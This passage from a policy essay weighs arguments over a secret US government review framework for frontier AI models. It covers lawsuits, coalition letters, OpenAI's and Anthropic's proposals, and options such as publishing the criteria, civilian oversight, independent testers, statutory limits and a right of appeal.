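Neither argument requires the government to hide everything. The lawsuit over the framework depends partly on this point. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the 30-day access period or the way officials choose trusted partners. Because officials have described the framework to private companies, the group infers that it is unclassified. It also argues that delay does permanent harm, since each model that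 goes through the review is subject to rules that outsiders cannot examine in time.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute makes a similar distinction in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He would withhold details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but publish the evaluation criteria and the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had friends in the White House. He also asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim and is still approved would remain liable for the damage.

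Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that national security or confidentiality may justify withholding some parts. The signers range from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Prosperity belongs to the network that went to court over Biden's order, so its objection to undisclosed authority is at least consistent.

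Another complaint in the letter is that secrecy favours big companies, which is also the main objection in Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions. The harm is limited for now, because American open-weight models are reportedly exempt, but a small company building a powerful closed model still has to guess what the government will want.

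Foreign opinion hardly features in any of this. The coalition's letter mentions China only as a rival to beat. On its page about the lawsuit, Protect Democracy notes in passing that the technology could shape "economies and governments abroad as well". Publication would help foreign customers, but they are not the reason for the campaign, and a compromise that satisfied Congress privately would not help them.

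The critics have the stronger case for publishing the framework. Its seven pages describe who may take part, how long officials have and how they approve partners, which would tell an attacker almost nothing. But the government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because they contain hacking problems that future models must not have seen in training.

### A more coercive and more open proposal

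A review can be mandatory without being secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, which makes it more coercive than Trump's order. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and say how they had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

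This has attractions for a foreign reader. An Indonesian bank could read what CAISI had found in a model and what OpenAI had done about it, and would know that the law gave the evaluator no power to stop the release. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who saw another advantage. He argued that having a civilian agency test models in mostly unclassified ways keeps the process from becoming a licensing regime, whereas the classified process in Trump's order makes that outcome more likely.

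The CAISI process would also not stop a commerce secretary from using export law to restrict a model after an alarming evaluation, and the published findings might even provide the reason. Foreign customers would learn more about the model but still couldn't be sure of keeping access to it.

OpenAI's plan has to be weighed with the company's own interests in mind. The Decoder observed that mandatory reviews would suit large, rich companies and could push cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The plan would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation. Beijing would probably see that ban as a trade barrier, and would then have a reason to defend Chinese companies.

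Practical objections are harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan, points out that many of the required tests do not exist, including agreed ways to measure whether people could lose control of a model. Companies may release a model once the deadline passes, so the requirement is binding only if CAISI has enough staff to finish the review in time. With its present small budget, CAISI would miss many deadlines, and foreigners would see companies routinely releasing models before the American safety review was finished.

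The institute contrasts this with a framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would answer the complaint that the review has no force, but it would also give the government legal authority to do what critics now accuse it of doing informally. OpenAI has kept to its own version, and said again in September that the country needs "more than voluntary commitments".

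### Design choices and their costs

*Publishing the criteria and some results* would do the most to address the trust claim, that foreigners will rely less on models the government has examined. The government could publish the framework while keeping the benchmark classified. Officials could also release yearly totals showing how many models they examined, for how long, what changes they requested and how many proposed partners they turned away. After 2014, companies published rough totals of surveillance orders without revealing any target. If officials had rejected few or no partners, the propaganda claim would be harder to make, but there is a risk that they rejected more. Other governments could also copy published rules more easily, which might make the precedent claim somewhat truer.

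*A civilian lead agency* would address the trust claim and part of the reaction claim, because the NSA's leading role feeds the suspicion that America wants new models for spying. The civilian agency would have to actually run the review. NIST put its name on the Clipper standard, but everybody knew the NSA had designed the algorithm. The NSA probably has the best people to judge a model's hacking ability, and a civilian agency would need years and far more money to match them. Changing the lead agency would also do nothing about Beijing's main fear, which is of the models themselves.

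*Independent testers* could vouch for the review to people who distrust every American agency. The experts on the Clipper panel examined the algorithm they were given, but the flaw was elsewhere. Testers would therefore need access to the whole process, including what officials asked developers to change. However, each additional group with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. The testers' independence also depends on who hires them. The September accord requires companies to engage an outside auditor, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they use. Foreign buyers may distrust an audit that the company itself paid for.

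*Testing shared with allies* gives some foreigners first-hand knowledge instead of an assurance. It would help with the trust claim in Britain, Japan and other countries that have asked to take part. It might also lead other countries to adopt inspection, the milder form of the precedent claim, rather than licensing. It would do nothing for Brazil or Indonesia unless the group grew well beyond close allies. China's army newspaper has already predicted a "small circle" of approved organisations, and a group of American allies testing the models that are best at hacking would look very much like one. Sharing would also slow the review if each partner wanted its own turn within the 30 days.

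*Limits set by statute* are the only option here that could properly address the June cut-off. A president can promise not to withdraw a model from foreign customers and break the promise the next day, but a law restricting the use of export controls against models already on sale would bind the government. That would help with the trust claim, and also with the reaction claim, because a rival can take seriously a commitment that is hard to reverse. The law would have to limit the Commerce Department's powers as well as the review, which the no-licensing clause did not do. It would also slow the government in a real emergency, so any workable version would need an exception, which customers would examine closely. Congress might also grant new powers along with the limits. A statute that let officials block a dangerous model would strengthen the precedent claim, even if it required a judge's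 approval.

*A right of appeal* would let a developer challenge a finding that its model is covered, or a customer challenge its removal from a list of partners. It would answer the propaganda claim better than a disclaimer, because state direction is harder to allege when companies can challenge the state before an independent tribunal and win. The tribunal could follow the Data Protection Review Court, which handles classified evidence by using judges with security clearances and an advocate for the absent party. The United States could also open the tribunal to foreign customers, as it opened that court to Europeans in 2022. But the court can take months to decide a surveillance complaint, and a tribunal for AI models would need to be much faster. Commerce kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, so a tribunal would have had to rule within about a week to make any difference in that case.
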